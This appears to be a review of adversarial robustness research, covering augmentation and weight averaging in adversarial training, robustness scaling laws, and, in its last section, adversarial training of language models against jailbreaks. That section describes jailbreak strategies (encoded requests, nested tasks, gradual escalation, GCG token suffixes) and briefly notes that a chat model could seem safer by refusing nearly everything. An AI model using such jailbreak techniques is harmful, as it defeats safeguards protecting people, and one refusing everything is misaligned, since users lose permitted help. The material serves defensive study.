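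- Flip and crop is the usual baseline. It mirrors half the images, pads each image by four pixels on every side and cuts out a random 32 × 32 window.
- Cutout blanks out a square at a random position.
- Mixup blends two images and blends their labels in the same proportion, such as 70% cat and 30% dog. A parameter $\alpha$ controls the mixture, and a small $\alpha$ gives blends close to one of the originals.
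- CutMix pastes a patch of one image onto another and mixes the labels by area.
- Learned policies combine simple operations such as rotation and contrast changes. AutoAugment searches for the combinations that give the best standard accuracy. RandAugment replaces the search with two settings, the number of operations and their strength.

### The early failures

Rice and colleagues tested whether data augmentation could prevent robust overfitting. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, tuned the strength of each method and attacked the networks with ten steps of PGD.

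| Added to flip and crop | Robust accuracy: best / final |
|---|---|
| Early stopping only | 53.3% / 53.1% |
| Cutout, 14-pixel square | 53.3% / 51.2% |
| Mixup, α = 1.4 | 53.7% / 50.9% |
| 500,000 pseudo-labelled Tiny Images | 59.8% / 52.9% |

(For early stopping, "final" is the epoch chosen on held-out images.)

Cutout and mixup reduced the decline, but neither clearly improved on early stopping. The extra photographs improved on it by 6.5 points at the best epoch. Their final figure was low mostly because robust accuracy was unstable, varying by almost ten points between epochs even after training had converged.

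Rice and colleagues argue that weak augmentation doesn't remove the overfitting, while strong augmentation makes the training images too hard to fit. The network trained with mixup shows signs of underfitting, with a final standard accuracy of 76.7%, compared with 81.8% for early stopping.

Mixing can also make labels unreliable. A 20-pixel CutMix patch covers 39% of a CIFAR-10 image, so the label moves 39% towards the second class even if the patch shows only sky. Unreliable labels cannot be the main problem on CIFAR-10, however, because CutMix later worked best there with patches of about that size.

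### Averaging the weights

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, got a different result by combining augmentation with weight averaging. Alongside the network's weights $\theta$, training keeps a running average $\theta'$, which it updates after every step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta.$$

Testing uses only the averaged weights. The average effectively covers the last $1/(1-\tau)$ steps. With $\tau=0.999$ and batches of 512 images, that is about 1,000 steps, or ten passes through CIFAR-10.

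A small linear example shows how the average can be robust when none of the individual models is. Suppose the useful weight stays at 1, while a second weight, fitted to noise, alternates between 0.9 and −0.9. For the input $(1,0)$ with label $+1$ and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6, the worst-case margin is $1-0.6\times1.9=-0.14$ at every step, so the adversary always succeeds. If $\tau=0.9$ and the average starts at $(1,\,0.9)$, its second weight goes from 0.9 to 0.72, 0.74 and 0.57 over the next three steps, and eventually stays within 0.05 of zero. The average then has a worst-case margin of about 0.37, so the attack fails.

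Weight averaging reduces noise only if the noise varies during training. If the second weight stayed at 0.9, its average would also stay at 0.9. In robust overfitting, later weights are worse than earlier ones, and the earlier ones gradually count for less in the average.

Rebuffi and colleagues therefore hypothesized that averaging helps most when robust accuracy stays stable during training but the models being averaged make different mistakes. Although averaging may also find flatter minima, they emphasize its similarity to an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks. Averaging the weights of linear classifiers gives the same result as averaging their output scores, and adversarially trained networks are often close to linear around each image.

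### With and without averaging

They trained a wide residual network, WRN-28-10, with TRADES and early stopping, and tested it with a combination of attacks about as strong as AutoAttack.

| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 49.7% |
| Padding and cropping | 53.7% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.5% |

(The CutMix figure without averaging follows from the paper's comparison of a single network with an ensemble.)

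CutMix was slightly worse than the baseline without averaging, as the earlier failures would suggest, but 3.1 points better with it. Over ten runs, the standard deviation was 0.4 points for the baseline and 0.2 for CutMix, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The first row also shows that simple cropping adds 11 points on its own, so augmentation was already useful, and the early trials had only failed to find anything better than cropping.

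Several measurements support the hypothesis. CutMix kept robust accuracy steady after the learning-rate cut. Three snapshots from one run had similar accuracy but made different errors: of the 10,000 test images, each snapshot misclassified an average of 888 that the other two got right. Averaging weights over more steps always helped CutMix, while the baseline did best at $\tau=0.9925$, which covers little more than one epoch.

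A network trained without augmentation should overfit more than one trained with cropping, yet it gained 7.5 points from averaging, the most of the three rows. Stable accuracy therefore can't be the only thing that makes averaging useful.

CutMix improved robust accuracy by 1.8 points on a ResNet-18 and by 2.9 points on the much larger WRN-70-16, which reached 60.1%. The gain on SVHN was only 0.5 points. Rebuffi and colleagues expected this, because SVHN photographs often contain several digits, and a pasted patch can make it unclear which one the label refers to.

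Mixup raised robust accuracy by only about a point, even with weight averaging, and worked best when the blends stayed close to one of the original images. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys fine detail that a robust network needs, whereas patches preserve it locally. Results with RandAugment give some support for this. Removing three operations that greatly alter pixel values (Invert, Posterize and Solarize) raised its robust accuracy from 55.5% to 56.5%. Adding CutMix to the remaining operations raised it further, to 58.1%.

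### Augmentation without averaging

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, argue that augmentation can beat early stopping without averaging if it is diverse and suitably hard. They measure hardness with a network that was adversarially trained without augmentation:

$$\text{hardness}=\frac{\text{robust accuracy on the original test images}}{\text{robust accuracy on the augmented test images}}.$$

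Their network had 46.9% robust accuracy on the original images and about 30% after a 15-degree rotation, so the rotation has a hardness of 1.56.

They trained networks with one transformation at a time at up to seven levels of hardness. As hardness increased, robust overfitting shrank for most transformations. Robust accuracy first rose, usually while standard accuracy fell, and then both fell. The best level depended on network size. For example, the best Cutout square was 8 pixels wide for a narrow network and 20 for a ResNet-18.

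Diversity had fewer drawbacks. Choosing at random from up to ten equally hard transformations improved both standard and robust accuracy, as did moving the Cutout square around instead of always blanking the same place. Varying the strength of a transformation improved standard accuracy in nearly all cases but robust accuracy in only a few.

Their own method, IDBH ("improved diversity and balanced hardness"), applies a flip, a crop, a colour or shape change, and a random erasure, each with a tuned probability and strength. The crop cuts out a random rectangle and places it at a random position on a black background. The table gives AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18, averaged over three runs.

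| Augmentation | Without averaging: best / final | With averaging: best / final |
|---|---|---|
| Flip and crop | 48.2% / 42.5% | 49.2% / 42.9% |
| Cutout | 49.2% / 47.8% | 50.2% / 48.8% |
| CutMix | 49.7% / 48.1% | 50.6% / 47.5% |
| AutoAugment | 49.2% / 48.7% | 49.5% / 49.6% |
| IDBH, strong version | 50.7% / 50.0% | 51.5% / 50.8% |

Without averaging, IDBH's final robust accuracy was 1.8 points above the baseline's best. All the "best" figures are slightly optimistic because Li and Spratling chose the epoch using test images. On SVHN, the best robust accuracy rose 7.1 points, from 47.5% to 54.6%, but the baseline had no augmentation.

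Tack and colleagues reported in 2022 that AutoAugment eliminated robust overfitting and greatly improved robustness. Li and Spratling reproduced the improvement against PGD, but under AutoAttack, which is stronger, AutoAugment's final accuracy was only 0.5 points above the baseline's best. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports getting more from AutoAugment by adding a loss term based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much predictions differ. In its experiments, the term raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 48.1% to 51.2% under another strong attack.

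### Do the two accounts conflict?

Both groups got their best results by combining augmentation with averaging, and they roughly agree on how much CutMix adds to an averaged ResNet-18 (1.8 points for Rebuffi and colleagues and 1.4 for Li and Spratling). They disagree about whether CutMix needs averaging. In Li and Spratling's experiments, CutMix added 1.5 points without averaging. Averaging then raised the best accuracy with CutMix by 0.8 points, no more than the 1.0 it added to the baseline.

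CutMix is not a clean test of the hypothesis because its robust accuracy was unstable, falling 1.7 points after its peak without weight averaging and 3.1 points with it. AutoAugment is a better test because its accuracy was almost flat. Averaging should therefore have helped AutoAugment more than it helped the baseline, but it raised AutoAugment's best accuracy by only 0.4 points.

The hypothesis may therefore hold only for some networks and training settings. Rebuffi and colleagues' ablation used a larger network, the TRADES loss and twice as many epochs. Li and Spratling also tuned CutMix to produce very small or very large patches more often, so that most of the image comes from one source. Harsher mixing might give weaker but more varied snapshots, and averaging them would then help more. Neither paper tests this directly.

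Later work mostly supports the emphasis on diversity. *Revisiting Adversarial Training Under Long Tailed Distributions* (2024) studied datasets in which some classes have far fewer images than others. It found that augmentation alone significantly improved robustness, and attributed the improvement to more diverse training data. But *Rethinking data augmentation for adversarial robustness* (2023) found that newer augmentations improved robustness only when combined with classical ones such as flips and rotations, and could reduce it when used alone.

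### Compared with extra data

The fairest comparison with extra data combines results from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of Rebuffi and colleagues' work, with ℓ2 results from the later paper. Within each row of the table, the architecture and attack are the same, and every network uses weight averaging. The diffusion images are a million DDPM samples, and the web photographs are the 500,000 filtered Tiny Images.

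| Network and budget | Baseline | CutMix | Diffusion images: alone / with CutMix | Web photographs: alone / with CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 54.4% | 57.5% | 60.7% / 60.7% | 63.1% / 62.1% |
| WRN-70-16, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 57.1% | 60.1% | 63.6% / 64.2% | 65.9% / 66.6% |
| WRN-28-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 72.6% | 76.1% | 77.4% / 78.7% | 80.1% / 81.0% |
| WRN-70-16, ℓ2 128/255 | 74.5% | 76.7% | 78.3% / 80.4% | 81.0% / 82.2% |

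Under the ℓ∞ budget, CutMix gives about half the gain of diffusion images and a third of the gain of web photographs. Some of the difference may come from longer training, since the ℓ∞ networks with extra images trained for 800 epochs instead of 400.

The gains from CutMix and extra data add up only partly, and how much they do depends on the network and the perturbation budget. For the smaller network under ℓ∞, adding CutMix to diffusion images gives no further gain, and adding it to web photographs lowers robust accuracy by a point. For the larger network under ℓ2, CutMix alone adds 2.2 points, diffusion images alone add 3.8, and the two together add 5.9, nearly their sum. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that the smaller network lacks the capacity to use both. The gains probably also overlap, because extra data and CutMix both reduce robust overfitting.

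Augmented images also stay close to their originals. Rebuffi and colleagues searched for each CutMix image's nearest neighbor among the CIFAR-10 training images, the test images and the other augmented images. The neighbor was a training image 84% of the time and a test image only 4% of the time. For web photographs, the shares were 30% and 29%. CutMix can make existing photographs harder to memorize, but it doesn't add new kinds of objects, such as a type of truck missing from the training set.

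Augmentation comes closer to matching the gains from extra data when it is combined with enough other regularization. On a WRN-34-10, Li and Spratling's augmentation method raised robust accuracy from 53.4% to 55.8% by itself, and to 58.2% with weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation. They list 59.5% for robust self-training, which uses extra data.

### Since 2025

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with guaranteed robustness, notes that the CIFAR-10 network with the highest accuracy under attack, 74%, was trained on 300 million generated images using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. A scaling law fitted in the work that produced this network predicts a limit of about 90%, which would take around $10^{30}$ operations to reach, a billion times as many. That leaves room for methods that need less compute, but no augmentation result so far comes near 74%.

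Other studies test whether augmentation can replace the compute-intensive attack during training. *The Power of Many* (2025) reports that a combination of diverse augmentations made a WRN-34-10 about as robust as PGD adversarial training did, in much less time. It measures robustness with PGD, the kind of attack that had overstated AutoAugment's benefit. By contrast, in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025), combining augmentations designed for blur, noise and changes of style reduced errors on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but the error rate under ℓ∞ attack was still at least 94%.

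## Does a shortage of data explain adversarial vulnerability?

Extra photographs, generated images and stronger augmentation all raise robust accuracy, so it is natural to conclude that networks are vulnerable because they have seen too few images. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. Some classifier is both accurate and robust on the task.
2. Current training methods would find such a classifier if they had enough data.
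3. Present datasets are too small for them to do so.

All three premises hold in the Gaussian model, where a classifier needs one training example to be accurate and on the order of $\sqrt d$ to be robust. For photographs, each premise needs its own evidence.

### Whether robust classifiers exist

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) argues that for some data, no classifier can be robust. If a class takes up enough of a high-dimensional sphere, nearly every point in the class lies close to its boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. For example, suppose a classifier divides a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions into two equal halves. A flat cut through the centre keeps the most points away from the boundary, but 99% of points still lie within 0.047 of the other half. This is because a point's distance from the cut is roughly the size of one of its coordinates, which is typically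 about 0.018.

The usual reply is that photographs do not fill a sphere evenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the theorem as a warning about geometry and doubts that it explains practical adversarial examples by itself, since images may lie near a structured set of much lower dimension. This reply is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10 images from different classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Human performance is also evidence, because people still recognize most attacked images, though not all. The first premise is therefore plausible for most photographs.

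### A scaling law for robust accuracy

The best evidence on whether more data would be enough comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They adversarially trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, using nearly every image only once. They repeated this with generators of different quality and fitted a formula to the test loss:

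$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images and $F$ is the generator's FID, which is zero for perfect images. The last term remains however large $N$ and $D$ become. A linear function then converts the loss $L$ to robust accuracy, $1.2575-0.7496\,L$. This is accuracy under a PGD attack that gives figures about a percentage point higher than AutoAttack.

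Their record network had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million samples, drawn mostly from 300 million generated images. With $F=1.65$, the FID of their best generator, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. The predicted robust accuracy is 73.6%, and the network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. Multiplying each term by 0.7496 divides the missing 26 points by cause:

| Cause, according to the formula | Points of robust accuracy |
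|---|---|
| Too few generated images | 5.6 |
| Too small a network | 4.4 |
| Generated images that differ from real ones | 6.1 |
| Loss that remains with perfect images and no limits on size | 10.2 |

Having too few images explains, by itself, about a fifth of the shortfall. The 6.1 points for image quality could also be attributed to a shortage of data, because a generator fitted to more photographs would probably produce better images, but data would still explain less than half of the shortfall.

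The study shows that earlier networks were trained on too few images for their size. A network less than a third as large as the previous record holder, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%, compared with the record holder's 70.69%.

### What ten more points would take

Ten points above the record is 83.7%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a second formula, in which additional images lose their value sooner when image quality is poor. The table applies both formulas and uses the same line to convert loss to accuracy.

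| Images and network | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|
| Current generated images, record network | no number is enough (limit 79.3%) | no number is enough (limit 74.7%) |
| Current generated images, unlimited network | no finite number (limit 83.7%) | no number is enough (limit 78.7%) |
| Perfect images, record network | 340 billion | no number is enough (limit 82.8%) |
| Perfect images, network enlarged to minimize computation | 22 billion | 270 billion |

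In the last row, the network would have 1.9 billion weights by the first formula and 23 billion by the second. The number of images would be about 45 and 550 times the 500 million samples used for the record, respectively.

This estimate is very uncertain. The two formulas agree closely on existing networks but differ by a factor of twelve on the hypothetical one. Refitting the first formula to include some omitted runs of small networks on large datasets raises the estimate from 22 billion to 33 billion. No generator in the study had an FID below 1.65, so "perfect images" lie outside the measured range. The relationship between loss and accuracy also can't stay linear, since the fitted line predicts 126% accuracy at zero loss. The calculation suggests only that a ten-point gain would need at least tens of billions of nearly perfect images, if this kind of network can achieve it at all.

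A different kind of network may need fewer generated images. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, used 50 million, a sixth of the number used to set the earlier record. Their vision transformers divide an image into small patches and learn how the patches relate to one another.

| Vision transformer | Epochs | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
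|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 71.3% |
| ViT-L/2, a larger version | 2,000 | 72.2% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 72.5% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 75.0% |

A larger network and longer training added 3.7 points here without new images, as we would expect if computation were the bottleneck. But this does not rule out a shortage of data in general. Longer training without generated images makes robust accuracy worse, so extra computation helps only when there are enough images.

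Another apparent advance since the scaling study has not held up. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds a filter to a trained network that blocks small variations in each internal feature around its average. A network that combines this filter with the record holder's architecture ranks first in Bunzel's 2026 comparison, but an adapted attack brought this RobustBench entry's score below the record.

### When the attack changes what people see

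The first formula predicts a ceiling of 89.8% with perfect images and unlimited size. To find out why it is not 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

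By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had changed the image so that most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, such as "dog" for a horse. The others no longer showed any clear object. If people labeled all the remaining 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%.

The match between 90.46% and 89.8% is less impressive than it looks. The second formula gives a ceiling of 86.8%. The three raters belonged to the research team, and they averaged 64% on the attacked images and only about 25 points more on the originals. They therefore mislabelled about a tenth of these images before any attack, so the attack accounts for six or seven of the missing points. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might have lowered the raters' accuracy further.

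Still, an adversarial example must by definition keep its correct label, and the study shows that images perturbed within the fixed budget of 8/255 do not always do so. More than a quarter of the record network's failures were on images whose class had arguably changed. Leaving those images out raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. To score 100% on the full benchmark, a classifier would have to give some images labels that people would reject, so the last several points are a poor target for any method.

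Removing the invalid images once would not fix the benchmark, because AutoAttack perturbs images differently for each network, and people would have to check each new set. A smaller perturbation budget would produce fewer invalid images, but it would make the test easier on images that could take a larger change and still be valid. Invalid images may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that looks partly like a dog after the weaker attack used in training, and adding more such images would teach the network the wrong answer more often.

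### Unlimited data on concentric spheres

A simple artificial task shows that unlimited data does not guarantee robustness. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres a point lies on. The spheres have radii 1 and 1.3, and a program can generate new examples throughout training. A robust classifier exists, because checking whether a point's distance from the center is above or below 1.15 gives the right answer under every perturbation shorter than 0.15. The trained networks misclassified extremely few random points, yet most points were close to one that the network got wrong.

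Both can be true because of the spheres' geometry. If a network in 500 dimensions mislabels one in ten million points on the inner sphere, at least half of that sphere lies within 0.23 of an error, wherever the errors are. That is less than the distance between the spheres. For the typical point to be more than 0.3 from an error, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 150 billion. In theory, the error rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples, so this would take about 15,000 times as much data.

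Other learners need very little data. If a learner is designed to use only a point's length, it can set its threshold from one example of each class. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a learner without this built in, which links any two points separated by less than a threshold slightly above $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41). In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while an outer point is about 1.64 from an inner one and 1.84 from another outer one. The inner points therefore link together and the outer points stay isolated, and a small perturbation changes the distances too little to alter this. The paper argues that a modest amount of data is enough for a nearly perfect classifier, even under attack. It also notes that standard networks are extremely difficult to train robustly on the spheres when the dimension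 is high.

The spheres therefore refute the second premise as a general rule, because the problem there lies with the learner. More data barely helps a network whose training favours the wrong kind of boundary, while a change of method solves the problem at once. The spheres do not show that photographs behave the same way, and nobody has a rule for recognizing cats as simple as measuring length.

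In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) consider a setting closer to images, where data lie on a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space. A classifier can then go wrong in many directions off the surface. They prove that adversarial training in balls around the examples becomes robust once the examples cover the surface densely enough, but that it uses data inefficiently. On their account, the amount of data needed for robustness depends on the method.

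### Adversarial training on a billion images

Far more real photographs are available for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained on up to 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. Most of the images have no class label, so the network learns to match each attacked image to a fixed text model's encoding of its caption. To reduce computation, they trained first on small versions of the images with one- or two-step attacks, then briefly on larger versions with three-step attacks.

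Their largest network reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, up from the previous best of 59.6%. Standard accuracy also rose, from 78.9% to 83.9%. But the network had five times as many weights as its predecessor and took about twelve times as much computation to train, so the 11.4-point gain in robust accuracy is not all due to data. Smaller runs help to separate the causes. The figures below come from a 20-step PGD attack.

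| Network | Different images available | Samples in the first stage | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 1.3 million | 256 million | 54.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 13 million | 256 million | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 13 million | 789 million | 58.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | 400 million | 2.56 billion | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 (larger) | 1.3 million | 256 million | 54.9% |
| ViT-H/14 | 13 million | 789 million | 60.5% |
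| ViT-H/14 | 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 68.2% |

Only the first two rows differ in data alone, and there ten times as many images add 1.4 points. The extra images also made a larger network and longer training more useful. On the original 1.3 million images, longer training brought diminishing returns and the larger network was only 0.2 points ahead of the smaller one. With 13 million images and longer training, it was 2.2 points ahead. A thousand times more images, together with twenty times more training, raised the larger network's robust accuracy by 13.3 points. ImageNet was therefore too small for these networks, in line with the third premise, although extra images did little until the network and the training grew too.

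Training on generated images can achieve about the same robust accuracy. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack after enlarging both the network and the generated dataset.

### Normal training on a billion images

Another explanation of adversarial examples predicts that normally trained networks will stay vulnerable even with enormous datasets. If a shortage of data were the only cause, they should become robust. According to this other explanation, images contain features that predict the label well but that an adversary can easily reverse, like the faint last coordinate in Prach and Lampert's coin-flip data. These features still predict the label when more data is added, so a normally trained network would keep using them.

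The evidence favours this second prediction. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) tested convolutional networks pretrained normally on a billion Instagram images or 100 million Flickr images. On ImageNet, they were no more robust under PGD and AutoAttack than similar networks without that pretraining. At a perturbation budget of 0.001, about a sixteenth of the usual 4/255, none of the study's convolutional networks had more than 30% robust accuracy. These networks are old and small by current standards, but normal training still gives little robustness on small datasets. In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), a wide residual network trained normally on CIFAR-100 has 78.89% standard accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adversarial training on the same images gives 25.70% accuracy under AutoAttack.

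Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, a much wider range. Their attacks include masks, noise, corruptions and changes of style. These are often plainly visible and don't use the network's gradients. The attacks' success rate on images the network had classified correctly fell by about 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in data. On the fitted line, it falls from 36% for the smallest dataset to 23% for the largest. Network size may explain part of that fall, since the networks trained on more data also tended to be larger. The most robust network, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected collection, and networks trained on about 155 times as much data from the web were nearly as robust.

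Those figures are weak evidence about robustness to AutoAttack. Even against the easier attacks, training on 18,000 times as many images eliminated only about a third of the failures. Billions of images improve robustness mainly when the network is trained on adversarially perturbed versions of them.

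## How many attack examples language models need in training

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. To defend against jailbreaks, developers find prompts that work, add them to the training data with a refusal as the correct answer, and repeat. This resembles adversarial training on images, but the meaning of "more data" is less clear than it is with images.

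### What counts as an example

Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, with no intermediate values between them. An attacker therefore can't just follow the gradient, as with pixels, but has to search through substitutions, which takes far more computation. Adversarial training on images makes a new attack for every example in every batch. Doing the same for text often takes too much computation, so attacks can be scarce even when there are plenty of requests to disguise.

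There is also no agreed equivalent of the budget $\varepsilon$. An attacker can rephrase a request, translate it, encode it, hide it in a long document or spread it over a conversation. Some rewrites make the request harmless, much as some attacks on CIFAR-10 images change the class that people see. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, gave a model with no refusal training a sample of prompts that people had written to break the paper's safeguards. Only about 16% of the prompts produced the harmful content, probably because many of them had changed the meaning of the original question.

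"One example" can therefore mean a single prompt, a family of attacks that share a strategy, or one step of the search that optimizes an attack. The choice of unit matters a lot. Suppose attackers use 20 families equally often, and each succeeds 80% of the time. Suppose also that training on 100 prompts from one family lowers its success rate to 5%, and training on 1,000 lowers it to 2%, without affecting the other families.

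| Invented training set | Success rate, families in training | Success rate, average over all 20 | Success rate, best remaining family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts from one family | 2% | 76% | 80% |
| 100 prompts from each of ten families | 5% | 42.5% | 80% |

Both sets have 1,000 prompts, but the second prevents far more attacks. Neither helps against an attacker who knows which families still work.

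### A few thousand attacks on a text classifier

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) carefully counted attack examples in an early study, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt, and paid contractors to find injuries that it missed. Every version of the classifier had 166,210 training examples. In the final version, 18,910 of these were adversarial: 1,492 written by hand, 12,514 machine paraphrases of handwritten ones, and 4,904 that people wrote with a tool that suggested word changes.

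Replacing 11% of the training set in this way roughly doubled the average time contractors took to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. On ordinary continuations, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. Both also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations, which was tolerable only because the story generator could offer another one.

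These times are for attacks like those in training. Members of the research team searched differently from the contractors and could still find blatant failures. Most attacks that beat the final classifier also beat the earlier ones, so the remaining failures had probably been there from the start.

A later study with larger models also found that training on a modest number of attacks does much to protect a model against the same kind of attack. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained text classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights on tasks such as spam detection. They used GCG, a gradient-guided search that adds ten tokens to the end of a text. Each round of training added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unmodified texts.

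After five rounds, which used at most 1,000 attacked texts in total, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unmodified texts usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total.

Howe and colleagues then changed the attack, and robustness carried over to a weaker method of choosing the added tokens. When they moved the tokens from the end of the text to 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. No model was reliably robust when the tokens came at the beginning. A person would probably call all of these the same attack, so a family of attacks can be much narrower than it looks.

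The quality of the training attacks matters too. Training on random tokens lowered the success rate of the optimized attack from above 95% to below 75% for small models, and helped large ones less.

### From one observed attack to a thousand variants

A developer who sees a new jailbreak may have only one example of it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether that is enough to defend against it. They took six attack strategies, including encoded requests, requests nested inside another task and gradual escalation over a conversation, and gave the defender one successful prompt from each. A language model then wrote 1,000 variants per strategy, which imitated the style of the observed prompt but asked for different harmful things. The researchers used these variants to fine-tune a classifier with 8 billion weights to block such prompts before they reached the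 chat model.

Averaged over three chat models, this reduced the success rate by 99.6% on new prompts using the same strategies and by 93.6% on modified versions of the strategies, such as a different cipher. The paper calls the modified versions "out-of-distribution", but each belongs to a strategy the defender had already seen, so the results do not show how much the success rate would fall for a seventh strategy.

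When Peng and colleagues trained a classifier on the observed prompts alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average over both test sets. Adding 1,000 variants per strategy cut this to 1.3%. They repeated examples in the smaller training sets until all the sets were the same size, so the gain came from variety, not longer training. Together with the reported reductions, the 1.3% average implies that the modified attacks succeeded about 40% of the time before the defence and about 2.5% afterwards.

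Using a stronger model to write the variants helped less than writing more of them. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest cut the attacks' remaining success rate by about 40%, but the improvement was not steady as models got stronger.

Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the harmless prompts used for training and testing all came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have partly adapted to that collection, so refusals could rise more on prompts from other sources.

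### Do short suffixes protect against long ones?

A suffix attack appends a string of tokens to a harmful request. Longer suffixes tend to be more effective but take longer to find, so training on them takes more compute. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that training on suffixes of length proportional to $\sqrt M$ is enough to defend against suffixes of length $M$.

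The theorem is about a simplified transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. The prompt contains $N$ solved examples of a regression problem, pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ with $y_i=\langle w,x_i\rangle$, and then a new input $x_q$ in $d$ dimensions. The model must use the examples to predict $\langle w,x_q\rangle$, because $w$ changes with every prompt. An attacker appends $M$ more examples and may shift each of their inputs by a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon$.

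If the model trains against $M_{\text{train}}$ attacked examples and then faces $M_{\text{test}}$, its expected squared error is at most

$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right).$$

The last term contains the fourth power of $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, so it stays the same if the test suffix becomes four times as long and the training suffix twice as long. The result assumes that neither suffix is much longer than the original prompt and that $\varepsilon$ is of order $\sqrt d$.

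However, the guarantee is weak. Before simplification, the bound is at least twice the total variance of the inputs' coordinates, while a model that always answers zero has an error of half that variance regardless of the attack. The theorem limits how quickly the error can grow with the length of the attack, but it does not show that the trained model is useful.

The formula for the trained model suggests that it gains robustness partly by moving towards that useless answer. For inputs with independent coordinates of variance 1, the model averages the vectors $y_ix_i$ to estimate $w$, then multiplies its prediction by a constant. With $d=20$, $N=100$ and $\varepsilon=\sqrt{20}$, the constant is 0.83 without adversarial training, 0.22 after training on suffixes of length 10, and 0.08 after training on suffixes of length 20. A chat model could similarly become safer by refusing nearly everything,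 so tests also need harmless requests.

Fu and colleagues adversarially trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. When training and testing both used the GCG search method, the correlation between attack success and $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ was above 0.7 for every model. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in all cases. These results support training on short suffixes, but they are weaker evidence for the square root, because attack success would probably also correlate with $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$. Both ratios rise with longer attack suffixes and fall with longer training suffixes.

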